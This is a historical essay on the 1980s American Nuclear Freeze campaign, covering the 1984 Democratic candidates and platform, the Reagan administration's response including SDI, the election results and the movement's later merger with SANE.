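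These rules were sensible for a committee with limited resources, but they left many local groups without a role. Any town could organise a petition or referendum, but canvassing for a congressional candidate made sense only where the race was competitive. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) suggests that the campaign may have turned from referendums to legislative work too early, before it had found a next step for its local activists.

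### Eight candidates and one position

In October 1983 seven Democratic presidential candidates debated arms control at Harvard. They spent much of the hour explaining how their positions differed, but all except Reubin Askew said they would support a freeze, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Democratic hopefuls define arms policies*. Before the New Hampshire primary in February 1984, Time's *Primed for a Test* reported that all the candidates, now including Jesse Jackson, favoured some kind of freeze.

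| Candidate | Position on a freeze | Other positions and record |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Cranston, senator from California | For; the United States should try it first and see whether Moscow followed | Made disarmament the centre of the campaign; voted for the B-1 bomber |
| George McGovern, former senator from South Dakota | For; the United States should try it first | Held no office, so had no current votes on weapons to defend |
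| Ernest Hollings, senator from South Carolina | For; the United States should try it first | Withdrew after New Hampshire |
| Walter Mondale, former vice president | For a bilateral freeze | Opposed the MX and the build-down; supported other new weapons |
| Gary Hart, senator from Colorado | For | Called human survival the overwhelming issue of the time |
| John Glenn, senator from Ohio | For | Opposed SALT II in 1979, for which Mondale attacked him |
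| Jesse Jackson, civil rights leader | For | Delegates pressed for a promise not to use nuclear weapons first |
| Reubin Askew, former governor of Florida | Refused to support one in October 1983; later favoured freezing the number of warheads | Withdrew after New Hampshire |

The candidates all supported a freeze, but Cranston, McGovern and Hollings went further than the movement. They wanted the United States to freeze first, while Forsberg had insisted on a bilateral freeze. In April 1983, Hart gave a speech titled "Arms Control: The Ultimate Issue," which MPR's *Minnesota Meeting* (1983) broadcast. Mondale wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year, according to a summary of the candidates' views in Time.

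Cranston tried hardest to become the movement's candidate after Kennedy decided not to run. He had cosponsored the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution and said he was the first candidate to support the freeze openly, in January 1982. In June 1983 he won straw polls in Alabama, California and Wisconsin. But he had voted for the B-1 bomber four times since 1975, most recently that summer. Cranston replied to his critics that a freeze would stop the B-1 and that the country needed a deterrent until then. He argued that bombers were the safest deterrent because they were too slow for a surprise attack and a president could call them back. Redmond and Stallone asked why, in that case, the country should spend billions replacing the B-52, which was even slower.

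A New Hampshire poll at the end of December 1983 found that 79 percent of registered Democrats and independents eligible to vote in the primary favoured a mutual freeze, but only 6 percent supported Cranston. Mondale had 32 percent, and 37 percent were undecided. Freeman (1984), who was working for Cranston, recorded these numbers in *Jo Freeman's Campaign Diary* and noted that the campaign manager could not explain why freeze supporters were going elsewhere. In North Dakota, which had approved a freeze in 1982, Freeman knew of three Cranston supporters. Cranston won about six of roughly 400 ballots (1.4 percent) in a party straw poll there.

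Cranston did badly in Iowa and New Hampshire and withdrew on 29 February. Freeman blamed the press and his lack of style, but also thought his rivals had taken over his issue. The candidates were so close together on the left that none could run against the others on policy. In Iowa, by her estimate, about half of Cranston's supporters left for McGovern. Some were farmers who disliked a remark by Cranston about farm prices, and others were left-wing voters for whom McGovern was a sentimental favourite. The more practical freeze activists mostly supported Mondale, who had the unions behind him and seemed more likely to win, or stayed uncommitted.

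Once nearly all the Democratic candidates had endorsed the freeze, its supporters had to choose between them on other grounds, such as experience, personality or the chance of beating Reagan. The candidates had little reason to offer the movement anything more. Activists unhappy with Mondale's support for new weapons could threaten to back Hart, but Hart's position on the freeze was much the same, and Mondale could expect most of them to return to him for the November election.

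Activists could have asked harder questions. Langille pointed out that they could define the freeze precisely enough to separate "the real doves from the hawks," for example by asking which weapons a candidate would stop. But a test based on votes for weapons would have counted against Cranston, who cared more about the issue than most of his rivals. Freeman thought activists should have looked at candidates' priorities instead, and should have seen the value of a major candidate whose first concern was disarmament. She had worked for him and was hardly neutral, but her distinction is useful because two presidents who both favour a freeze may give very different amounts of time and political capital to getting one.

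Freeze Voter mailed out 1,000 questionnaires and got a mixed response. In April 1984 it was still waiting for a consensus on a candidate, because both Hart and Mondale had acceptable positions and nobody knew which was more likely to defeat Reagan. Maar describes a split between activists who supported Jackson and pragmatists who supported Mondale. The lack of agreement may have lost the movement some influence. Mondale finished only about 450,000 votes ahead of Hart out of about 18 million, so both men had reason to bargain for an organised bloc of freeze voters.

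The agreement among the candidates was still an achievement. Langille credited the movement with making all of them explain their views on a range of weapons that reporters would have ignored in earlier campaigns. The agreement also meant that the Democrats were almost certain to nominate a freeze supporter.

### What the platform promised

After Cranston withdrew, some of his supporters turned to the party platform. His Minnesota organiser won a place at the state convention to argue for an arms control text that his campaign had drafted. Maine Democrats called for an "immediate" mutual freeze, according to Maine: Encyclopedia's *Democratic Party Platform 1984* (1984). At the national convention in San Francisco in July, more than 150 delegates, about 4 percent of the total, were Freeze Voter activists.

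The Democratic Party promised in its national platform that a Democratic president would challenge the Soviet Union to stop the arms race on 20 January 1985, the day of the inauguration. The president would begin temporary moratoria and continue them for a fixed period of negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did the same. They would cover:

- underground nuclear tests and tests of anti-satellite weapons;
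- testing and deployment of all weapons in space;
- testing and deployment of new long-range ballistic missiles;
- deployment of nuclear-armed cruise missiles launched from the sea.

These steps "should lead promptly to the negotiation of" a comprehensive freeze on testing, production and deployment. Forsberg had asked for the whole freeze at once, but the Democrats left it to a later negotiation. Their moratoria did not cover production, so both countries could have gone on making warheads and missiles while they talked.

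But the plank was close to what the Freeze campaign was asking for by then. In December 1983 its delegates had voted for suspensions that covered almost the same weapons and would also come before negotiations on a full freeze. The main difference was that the campaign wanted Congress to withhold the money, which it could do whoever was president, while the platform depended on a Democrat winning the White House.

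In some ways the Democrats offered more than a freeze. They promised to end production of the MX and the B-1 without waiting for Moscow. They also promised to seek a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, which the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution had left out. But they also said in the platform that without suitable arms control agreements they would proceed with "necessary modernization of our strategic forces." A Democratic president could have used that sentence to justify most of the weapons the platform did not cancel by name.

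The Swarthmore College Peace Collection calls Freeze Voter's work a major factor in the strength of the arms control section, which is plausible given how many delegates belonged to the group. But nearly every candidate had endorsed a freeze months before the convention, so the party would probably have included some version of one anyway. Freeze Voter may have had more influence on the details than on whether the platform included a freeze.

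Mondale made a similar but less detailed promise in a primary campaign brochure, which appears in Democracy in Action's *1984 Democratic Presidential Primary*. He said he would "sit down with the Russians" and work out a mutual and verifiable freeze. He gave a fuller account of his plans in *Arms Control and the 1984 Election*, where he said he would press for negotiations on a freeze, send an updated SALT II back to the Senate, hold annual summits with Soviet leaders and drop the plan to put MX missiles in fixed silos.

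In the same essay, Mondale supported the Trident submarine, the Stealth bomber and cruise missiles because he thought they would deter an attack without inviting one. He would also build the Midgetman, a small mobile missile with a single warhead, if there was no freeze or other effective agreement. These positions were formally consistent with his support for a bilateral freeze, but SALT II had taken seven years to negotiate, as he noted. If a freeze took nearly as long and the Soviet Union refused the moratoria, a Mondale administration could have spent its whole first term building new nuclear weapons while sincerely supporting a freeze.

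### The results in November

Mondale kept arms control in the campaign. *Mondale, Ferraro Pledge End To Nuclear Arms Buildup* (Hirschorjn and Neer, 1984) reported that he and his running mate, Geraldine Ferraro, told 3,500 supporters they would end the nuclear arms race on the day they first appeared together in San Francisco. One of his television advertisements, *Arms Control 5* (Museum of the Moving Image, 1984), contrasted Reagan with John F. Kennedy and the next four presidents, all of whom had signed agreements with Moscow. But Maar argues that Mondale never made arms control a defining issue of the election. A peace movement history on culture-of-peace.info even calls Mondale's position in the televised foreign policy debate more militaristic than Reagan's. That claim is hard to reconcile with Mondale's opposition to the MX and to weapons in space, but it shows how disappointed some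 freeze supporters were.

Reagan won 49 states, partly because he had changed how he talked about nuclear weapons. Freeze Voter's "all-out attempt" to replace him failed.

Freeze Voter did better in congressional races, where its candidates won four of the eight Senate races it targeted and 25 of the 35 House races. Paul Simon, the congressman who had lost patience with the freeze debate, took a Senate seat from the Republicans in Illinois, and Tom Harkin took another in Iowa. These totals are weak evidence of Freeze Voter's influence, because some of its candidates, such as Senator Carl Levin of Michigan and Representative Gerry Studds of Massachusetts, were incumbents who might have won without its help. The group aimed to work in close races, where volunteers can change the result, but the list of winners doesn't show how often they did.

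According to *Donkey Work* (Andelic, 2015), many voters in 1984 chose Reagan for his leadership and a Democratic representative to protect their benefits, and saw no contradiction. A Democrat who supported the freeze could therefore win for reasons unrelated to it. Before the election, some people estimated that Freeze Voter might gain twelve House seats and help end Republican control of the Senate. The Republicans lost Senate seats but kept their majority.

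### The Republican supporters

Two years earlier the freeze had divided both parties. In Washington state the Republican Doug Jewett ran against Henry Jackson, the Democratic senator who sponsored the rival resolution in 1982. In a commercial shown in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, Jewett's campaign attacked Jackson for opposing a bilateral and verifiable freeze. Two other Republicans, Hatfield in the Senate and Conte in the House, had sponsored the freeze resolution.

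In 1984 Freeze Voter mostly ignored Republicans like these. The Swarthmore history names seven of its Senate candidates, all Democrats. The list is incomplete, so Freeze Voter may have helped Hatfield, who was running for re-election that year. But he would have been an unlikely choice under its rules, because the committee was looking for close races in which only one candidate supported a freeze, and he won easily.

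There is little sign that the campaign's alliance with Democrats drove Hatfield away. Maar considers his support for the freeze probably sincere, and nothing suggests that he withdrew it. The campaign may have done more damage to its relations with other moderate Republicans. Simon's opponent in Illinois was Charles Percy, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Freeze Voter's candidate in Maine ran against William Cohen, who had helped devise the build-down. Neither man supported the Kennedy–Hatfield freeze, but both had looked for a compromise between it and Reagan's policy. The movement lost a potential partner when Percy was defeated, and it gave Cohen, who won, a reason to resent it.

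Freeze Voter would have found it difficult to stay neutral between the parties. Its main aim was to elect a president who would negotiate a freeze, and the Republican candidate was Reagan. It also wanted a pro-freeze majority in the Republican-controlled Senate, which in practice was almost the same as wanting a Democratic majority, because most of the freeze's supporters there were Democrats.

The campaign's allies also began to connect the freeze with the rest of the Democratic programme. In 1982 Harold Willens had removed a clause about social spending from the California measure to avoid losing votes. In June 1984 the public employees' union, AFSCME, linked the two issues again at its convention. Its resolution *Nuclear Weapons Freeze* (1984) complained that Reagan was paying for the arms buildup by cutting domestic programmes. This was a good argument for union members, but less attractive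 to Republicans who supported both a freeze and the cuts.

After the election, Freeze Voter tried again to reach Republicans. The Swarthmore history lists Paula Hawkins and Alfonse D'Amato among the Senate candidates it supported in 1986, and Pete Wilson in 1988. These entries may be mistakes, since Wilson had opposed the California freeze measure in 1982. The evidence of a change is firmer for 1988, when the committee sent arms control information to convention delegates of both parties and helped survey Republican candidates. By then all of its staff had announced they would resign after the election.

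## How the Reagan administration competed for the issue

Reagan never supported the freeze, but from the spring of 1982 his staff tried to keep him acceptable to voters who did. With Democrats backing the freeze, the administration attacked the people behind the campaign and offered their supporters something that sounded similar. In 1984 Reagan won the votes of millions of people who wanted a freeze.

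### What the White House planned

According to *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), the administration worried more about protests in Europe than at home until the end of 1981. The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution changed that. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." McFarlane told Wittner that they also saw it as a threat to Reagan's re-election.

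Maar found some of the administration's plans in the Reagan Library. On 16 April 1982 Red Cavaney, who dealt with outside groups for the White House, warned that the freeze might soon crowd out every public issue except jobs. He thought it would be very hard to "totally neutralize" the movement, so he suggested that officials try to reduce its influence. He advised them to work through the press and friendly think tanks, and not to deride the movement's supporters, whose beliefs might have moral roots. The administration largely followed this approach, agreeing that nuclear war would be terrible but arguing that military strength was the best way to prevent it.

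James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, James Baker, also wanted the administration to borrow the movement's vocabulary. Unless it adopted "freeze language," he wrote, it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement." Historians rarely have such direct evidence of co-optation. Reagan's support for the Jackson–Warner resolution, which called for a freeze after reductions, was consistent with this advice.

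William Clark, the national security adviser, proposed a wider publicity campaign on 22 April. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) quotes his memo at length. Clark wanted officials to meet freeze supporters and look for common ground. He did not want the White House to become the enemy of "Billy Graham, or 40 Catholic Bishops, or the Mayor of Pella, Iowa."

Baker put Gergen in charge of publicity and McFarlane in charge of policy. Their working group fought the referendums that autumn, though the administration denied running such a campaign. In Wisconsin, Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House Office of Public Liaison, organised an "Anti Freeze Effort." Officials phoned and wrote to the governor, sent speakers and placed newspaper articles. The freeze won there and almost everywhere else it was put to a vote. Peterson concludes that the White House did not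 properly carry out Clark's plan before the midterm elections. Three weeks after the elections, Dole was still asking for someone to coordinate the response.

The staff also looked for ways to split the coalition. The Republicans had just lost 7 percent of the Catholic vote compared with 1980, and a December 1982 memo suggested winning it back with abortion, an issue on which Reagan agreed with the bishops. In public, officials stayed polite to the bishops and claimed that the administration disagreed with nothing in their letter on war and peace.

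Cavaney, at the White House, assumed that nearly all Protestant evangelicals opposed the freeze, but a poll showed that they favoured it by about three to one. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported a Gallup survey in which most evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear policies and would also have supported a freeze under the right conditions. Reagan could therefore keep these voters without changing their minds about the freeze.

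### The charge of Soviet influence

Reagan did not always follow the advice to be polite. In October 1982 he told veterans' groups that the freeze was the work of people who wanted "the weakening of America" and were manipulating honest supporters. On 11 November, nine days after most of the referendums, he said at a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped create and sustain the movement.

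When reporters challenged him, Reagan cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman, the Democrat Edward Boland, replied that FBI and CIA officials had "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage, or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement." In March 1983 the government released a declassified version of the FBI's report, which reached the same conclusion.

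Reagan repeated the charge anyway. In December 1982 he said that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981. Forsberg had published her Call ten months before that, and Hatfield had offered his amendment in 1979.

As Peterson points out, Moscow did try to exploit Western protests. In March 1982, Brezhnev announced a halt to new SS-20 missiles in European Russia, hoping to weaken support for the missiles NATO was about to deploy. Reagan could have defended this weaker claim without saying that Moscow started or ran the movement.

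Reagan's allies made similar attacks. Jerry Falwell, the head of the conservative religious group Moral Majority, paid for newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers." White House files also contain *Nuclear Freeze Lobby Scandal* (1983), a proposal from a private group called the Counter Freeze Committee.

Peterson thinks the accusation persuaded few people but left some doubt, partly because the Freeze had no single leader who could answer it. The doubt cannot have spread far, since support for a freeze was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982. Forsberg's insistence on a bilateral freeze probably helped, as did endorsements from bishops and former officials, who were hard to present as Soviet agents.

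### The strategic case and the replies

There were much better arguments against a freeze, and not only Republicans made them. Charles Krauthammer, the columnist who called the freeze strategically vacuous, had written speeches for Mondale in 1980. He and other critics raised the same objections as the Heritage Foundation about Soviet superiority, bargaining power and verification.

Reagan spoke of a Soviet "margin of superiority." In *A Freeze Makes No Sense*, another Heritage paper from 1982, Barlow wrote of "critical strategic force advantages." According to Peterson, the Soviet Union was well ahead in land-based missiles, but the United States was ahead at sea and in the air.

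Critics of the freeze had a stronger case in Europe. By the administration's count, the Soviet Union led 600 to 0 in intermediate-range nuclear forces. A freeze in 1982 would have preserved that gap, because NATO was not due to deploy its own new missiles until late 1983. NATO also relied on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion, so the gap worried even people who thought a nuclear attack unlikely.

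In The Texas Observer (1982), Forsberg answered the claim of Soviet superiority. She said that each country was ahead in some weapons and behind in others, and that parts of both arsenals were vulnerable. But neither side could disarm the other by striking first, which she called "a stable balance." This was a good answer about the arsenals as a whole, though it offered little to Europeans within range of the SS-20s.

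Supporters also argued that closing the gap with counterforce weapons would make both countries less safe. One missile with several accurate warheads can threaten three to ten enemy missiles in their silos, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The best point about the freeze*. Physics Today's *The freeze and the counterforce race* quoted a warning that Soviet leaders might respond by adopting "launch on warning," which means firing as soon as their sensors report an attack. This would be cheap, but a false alarm could start a war. On this view, the MX missile was dangerous even if the Soviet Union was ahead, and stopping it was the main benefit of a freeze.

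A critic in Physics Today called the link between a freeze and the prevention of war "tenuous indeed," because countries go to war over conflicting interests. A freeze would have left both those conflicts and all the existing warheads in place.

The argument about bargaining power also depended on the missiles in Europe. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel NATO's deployment if Moscow removed all of its SS-20s, a proposal known as the zero option. If a freeze had cancelled the deployment first, the United States would have had much less to trade. In March 1983 Reagan told the National Association of Evangelicals that a freeze "would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously in Geneva."

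This argument was reasonable for a government that wanted a deal, but freeze supporters had reason to doubt that the Reagan administration wanted one. Peterson writes that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, expected Moscow to reject it and thought the refusal would be useful propaganda. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk near Geneva, and Washington rejected it.

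The two sides disagreed about verification because they had different parts of the freeze in mind. Satellites can detect a missile test or a new silo. Forsberg's case for a complete ban relied on this, because under such a ban a single new missile would be a violation. But satellites cannot see workers assembling a warhead indoors. Verifying a ban on warhead production would have required inspectors inside Soviet factories, and nobody knew whether Moscow would admit them.

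### How Reagan changed his language

In October 1981 Reagan said that a nuclear war limited to Europe was possible. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Cavaney had written his memo only the day before the address, so the memo probably reflects a change that had already begun.

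Reagan could still change his image, since 56 percent of people in that month's AP/NBC poll on the freeze had not yet formed an opinion of his disarmament policies. But he was inconsistent. In March 1982 he said that a freeze did not go far enough, then two weeks later that it would leave the United States open to attack. He made his accusation about foreign agents seven months after telling protesters that he was with them. In his March 1983 speech to evangelicals, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire." Peterson sees this as vacillation, but whether or not anyone planned it, conservatives and worried voters could each find a speech they liked.

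By the end of 1983 the White House was more disciplined. On 20 November nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed." His staff listed 26 possible responses, none of which disputed how terrible a nuclear war would be. Gergen wanted to shift the discussion to how to prevent one, so that officials could answer that Americans should support Reagan's policies. Secretary of State George Shultz gave an interview right after the broadcast, and a sympathetic lobby group held 110 press conferences the next morning.

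In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sharing a room with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and asked whether, if they could understand each other, they would argue about their governments or talk about their children and jobs. According to Maar, one bewildered staff member asked, in cruder words, who had written the speech.

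Historians disagree about why Reagan changed. Maar and Wittner stress pressure from the movement, while others stress his own dislike of nuclear weapons. Peterson notes that in 1945, when Reagan was an actor, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them. These explanations are compatible, since Reagan could have long held these beliefs and voiced them when he did because of political pressure.

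### Arms reductions and a missile shield

Reagan also needed policies to offer as an alternative to the freeze. On 9 May 1982, sixteen months after taking office, he presented his proposal for START in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois. Santese traces the speech to recommendations from the working group's first meeting. Reagan had wanted to finish his buildup before negotiating, and she argues that public opinion, Congress and the NATO allies forced him to move earlier.

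Reagan's proposal called for cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest. Many observers thought he had designed it to fail, and the journalist Strobe Talbott suggested renaming the talks from START to "STALL." But the proposal was an effective answer to the freeze, because reducing arsenals sounded more ambitious than freezing them. Three months later the House voted, by a margin of two, to put reductions before a freeze.

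On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began its second freeze debate, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a system that could shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. He asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." Opponents soon named it "Star Wars." Unlike a freeze, SDI was meant to provide safety without an agreement with the Soviet government. About three quarters of Americans already believed, wrongly, that their country had a fairly effective defense against nuclear weapons, so they may have found the idea less far-fetched than many scientists did.

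Some of Reagan's allies had hoped that missile defense would undercut the Freeze. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to him that it would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the Freeze's supporters. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation predicted in *Conservative Digest* that a similar system "would turn the grass-roots nuclear freeze movement inside out." Santese also points to the timing, since Reagan's popularity was falling and votes on the freeze and the MX were approaching.

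Reagan probably believed in SDI, and people around him also saw its political uses. The evidence does not prove that he launched it to defeat the Freeze. The announcement surprised Shultz and several other advisers, which would be odd if the interdepartmental group had planned it.

SDI was hard to campaign against. Activists could demand that Congress cancel the MX, but SDI was only a research project, with nothing yet to deploy. Organisers warned in their fact sheets that it would take the arms race into space and violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They held no public events about it because they found it hard to mobilise people against something so abstract. For the rest of 1983 they concentrated on the freeze and the missiles in Europe.

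The House passed its freeze resolution six weeks after Reagan announced SDI, and support for the freeze held steady in the polls that year. Both facts count against Maar's view that the campaign could not recover from SDI. SDI may have done more damage over time, by giving the press and the public something else to argue about. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and then began asking about SDI. Maar also mentions another setback, in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and Americans became even less willing to trust Moscow.

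### Why the freeze did not decide the 1984 election

Reagan won 59 percent of the vote in November 1984. If 70 percent of voters supported a freeze, then at least 29 percent of voters, or about half of Reagan's, both supported it and voted for him. This assumes that voters held the same views as the general public, but it fits Kehler's recollection that Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on the freeze.

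Most of these people were voting on other issues. In an ABC exit poll, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win*, 16 percent of voters had the freeze in mind, and two thirds of them chose Mondale. If the other third had also chosen him, Reagan would still have won by about 54 percent to 46.

Even the 16 percent may exaggerate how much the freeze mattered. ABC let people name as many influences as they liked, so the figure includes voters for whom the freeze was a minor consideration. Frankovic (1985) warned in *The 1984 Election* that answers to such questions depend heavily on how pollsters ask them.

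Other surveys also put nuclear weapons behind the economy. The American National Election Studies' *Overview of the 1984 National Election Studies* reports on a University of Michigan survey in which people named the country's most important problems. Government spending and the budget came first with 36 percent, followed by unemployment with 29, while disarmament had 16 and nuclear war 12. In Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Post Election Study* (1984), a survey of 3,000 people that the Republicans commissioned after the election, 17 percent mentioned the economy as an issue that had been important to them, 14 percent taxes and 11 percent the nuclear arms race.

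But low salience explains only part of the result. When the same Republican survey asked which of seven issues would need the most government attention in 1985, nuclear arms control tied with unemployment at 18 percent, just behind the budget deficit at 21 percent. Many people who cared about arms control were evidently content with Reagan. The Republican position on the issue attracted 49 percent of people to the party and pushed 28 percent away.

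Those figures suggest that Reagan had largely neutralised an issue that should have helped the Democrats, although the survey did not ask which candidate people trusted more on arms control and its sponsor was not impartial. In the Michigan study, 52 percent of Reagan's voters wanted the United States to get tougher with the Soviet Union and only 23 percent wanted more cooperation. Some of them may have thought a tough president would negotiate a better freeze. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs*, similarly described Americans as opposed to communism but unwilling to be assertive with the Soviets.

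The January speech may have helped reassure people. In the Michigan study, only 24 percent said Reagan had ever made them feel afraid. The figure was 47 percent among Mondale's voters and 11 percent among Reagan's. There is no matching figure from 1982, so this cannot show that the change of language made the difference. Reagan had still signed no arms agreement with Moscow, but in June 1984 Crisis Magazine's *The New Nuclear Debates* (1984) noted with surprise that nuclear weapons had not yet become a major campaign issue.

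The economic recovery was probably more important than the speech. Reagan's approval rating was only 35 percent in January 1983, after a year in which unemployment averaged 9.6 percent. Average unemployment fell to 7.4 percent in 1984. The race was level when he gave the speech that January, and he pulled ahead over the following months as the economy grew. On election day, 49 percent of voters felt better off than four years earlier, and they chose him by 84 percent to 15. Frankovic thought that the election campaign had hardly mattered and that voters wanted continued economic success, without caring much how they got it. The recovery also weakened one of the freeze movement's arguments. During the recession, many Americans had resented paying for missiles while the government cut social programmes.

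Mondale made things easier for Reagan by promising to raise taxes to reduce the deficit. About a quarter of voters gave a possible tax increase as a reason for voting against Mondale, according to Time's *Election '84*. Leadership was the deciding issue for 28 percent of voters, and 83 percent of them chose Reagan. Time found that one related issue, military spending, hurt the president. One voter in five cited it as the main influence on their vote, and 61 percent of those voters supported Mondale.

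Mondale tried to use arms control against Reagan. In *The Second Presidential Debate of 1984* he said that Reagan had needed three years in office to discover that most Soviet missiles were on land. He was attacking Reagan's competence, but many voters considered Mondale himself a weak leader, and they learned little from the attack about what a freeze would do for them. In the Republican survey, 22 percent of people named taxes as one of the Democrats' main messages, and 9 percent named nuclear arms control.

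## Whether the alliance caused the movement's decline

The dates only partly support the view that the Freeze campaign declined because it tied itself to a losing party. The Democrats put a freeze in their platform in July 1984 and lost 49 states that November, and three years later the campaign merged with another organisation. But press interest was fading before the Democrats wrote their platform, and activists ran some of their largest efforts after the election.

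### What shrank after 1984

Writers disagree about how far the movement fell. NuclearBan.US, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, says the American peace movement "nearly went extinct" immediately after Reagan's re-election. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, accepts that the Freeze campaign faltered but argues that the wider disarmament movement kept growing. Cortright has a stake in the argument because during this period he was executive director of SANE (the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy), a large anti-nuclear group founded in 1957.

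Attendance at demonstrations fell most steeply. When the UN held another special session on disarmament in 1988, 60,000 people demonstrated in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*. That is 6 to 8 percent of the June 1982 crowd. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1982 march was a record and by 1988 the superpowers had signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles.

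The press lost interest earlier. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Freeze campaign* describes a "rapid falloff in mass media attention after 1983," and Gallup stopped asking about the freeze in September 1984. Heaney (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, searched *The New York Times* for articles on anti-nuclear protest and found high coverage from roughly 1977 to 1990. But his search terms would also catch protests against nuclear power stations and marches in Europe, so his count is a poor measure of Freeze coverage. Nuclear war stayed in popular culture after coverage of the campaign fell. Maar mentions Fishbone's 1985 hit about a party during a nuclear war and a 1986 Megadeth album cover showing the United Nations in ruins.

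Funding kept rising until the 1984 election. Freeze Voter raised more than five times as much as the sponsored walks of October 1983 did, but most of its money was for a single purpose that ended on election day. By the 1988 election, all of its staff had given notice.

Membership held up best. SANE's membership peaked at 100,000 in 1984, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Cortright puts the peak for SANE and similar groups in 1986. By either account, many people were still paying dues to a peace organisation after the Democrats had adopted the freeze.

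### Arguments over strategy and the merger with SANE

After the election, activists had to decide what to do with a demand that most of the public supported but the president had rejected. Some wanted to concentrate on a "quick freeze" on nuclear testing, reasoning that a government that could not test new warheads would soon stop developing them. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing unilaterally, which gave them something definite to ask of Reagan. SANE and the Freeze collected more than a million signatures in three months for a joint halt to testing. That November a delegation took boxes of the petitions to Gorbachev at the Geneva summit.

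Others had lost patience with petitions. Organisers from Oregon Peaceworks, one of the strongest state groups in the Freeze, called on people to walk onto the Nevada Test Site and obstruct the explosions. They helped form a group called American Peace Test in 1986. Police arrested more than 13,000 people at the site between 1985 and 1988, including Cortright.

Forsberg objected to narrowing the demand. In interviews that Catherine Cevoli later published with ZNetwork, Forsberg recalled proposing that Congress release money for new nuclear weapons only if the president had offered a freeze and Moscow had refused it. Her colleagues instead opposed particular weapons, but she thought "the whole ball of wax was the problem." William Sloane Coffin, the minister who later led the merged organisation, told Cevoli that the movement had been too timid. He said it had not called clearly for abolition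 and its leaders had been wary of linking disarmament at home with disarmament abroad.

Readers of the movement's own magazine, Nuclear Times, had the same argument. In 1987, one complained that diversity had diluted the movement and argued that it should use massive demonstrations in Nevada to stop nuclear testing first, then production. The editors applauded those who went to Nevada but replied that not everyone could travel there, and encouraged people to work for peace in their own communities too.

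SANE had experienced lobbyists in Washington, while the Freeze campaign existed mainly to support state and local groups. When the two organisations discussed a merger, some of the Freeze's local activists had concerns about SANE and about Cortright personally. Ed Glennon, who had reported those concerns for *Nuclear Times*, defended himself in a letter to the same issue. He wrote that the magazine should also have reported "extensively" on organisational problems inside both groups in 1985 and 1986, and that it had usually shielded the movement's leaders from serious criticism.

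The merger took place in November 1987, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Peace Action Records*. *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy* reports that the new organisation, SANE/FREEZE, had 170,000 members, 24 state affiliates and more than 240 local groups. In January 1988 more than 100 Texan activists met in Austin to ratify the merger, The Texas Observer (1988) reported. SANE/FREEZE was the largest peace group in the country, but its membership equalled only about 1.5 percent of the 11 million people who had voted for a freeze in 1982. It also made a ban on nuclear testing its first step towards disarmament, so a freeze was no longer its main demand.

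Some local groups were recovering by then. The Los Angeles Times article *Anti-Nuclear Forces Pick Up From Point Zero* described a SANE/FREEZE chapter on the city's Westside that had 1,300 members and two paid staff and had just raised more than $10,000 in one day. Its activists said that money and recruits were much easier to find than before, which implies that both had been scarce in the preceding years.

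### Rival explanations

David Meyer, a scholar of social movements at the University of California, Irvine, thinks American institutions are very good at absorbing dissent. In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) traced the end of the Freeze to the ideas of James Madison, who wanted to divide political power so that no faction could seize all of it. Divided power gives dissenters many places to be heard, such as town meetings, congressional hearings and primaries. Few of these can change nuclear policy, and each uses up time and people. Meyer argues that the system breaks up movements by marginalising them, depoliticising them and drawing them into institutions. The Freeze's history offers examples of all three. Reagan accused activists of serving foreign agents, Ground Zero Week treated nuclear war as a subject for public education, and the resolution in Congress turned marchers into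 lobbyists.

Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that most supporters leave a movement when governments appear able to manage the danger, even if the danger remains, rather than because they are tired. Mass movements against nuclear weapons usually begin when experts lose an argument inside the government and turn to the public for help. They grow around a demand simple enough to fit on a placard. Officials respond with negotiations and calmer language, and some of the experts return to working inside the government. The demand then seems less urgent, and the people who remain in the movement find it harder to agree.

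The earlier campaign against nuclear testing lost momentum without being absorbed by a political party. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. That treaty and then the Vietnam War weakened the movement, even though the number of tests rose as both countries moved them underground.

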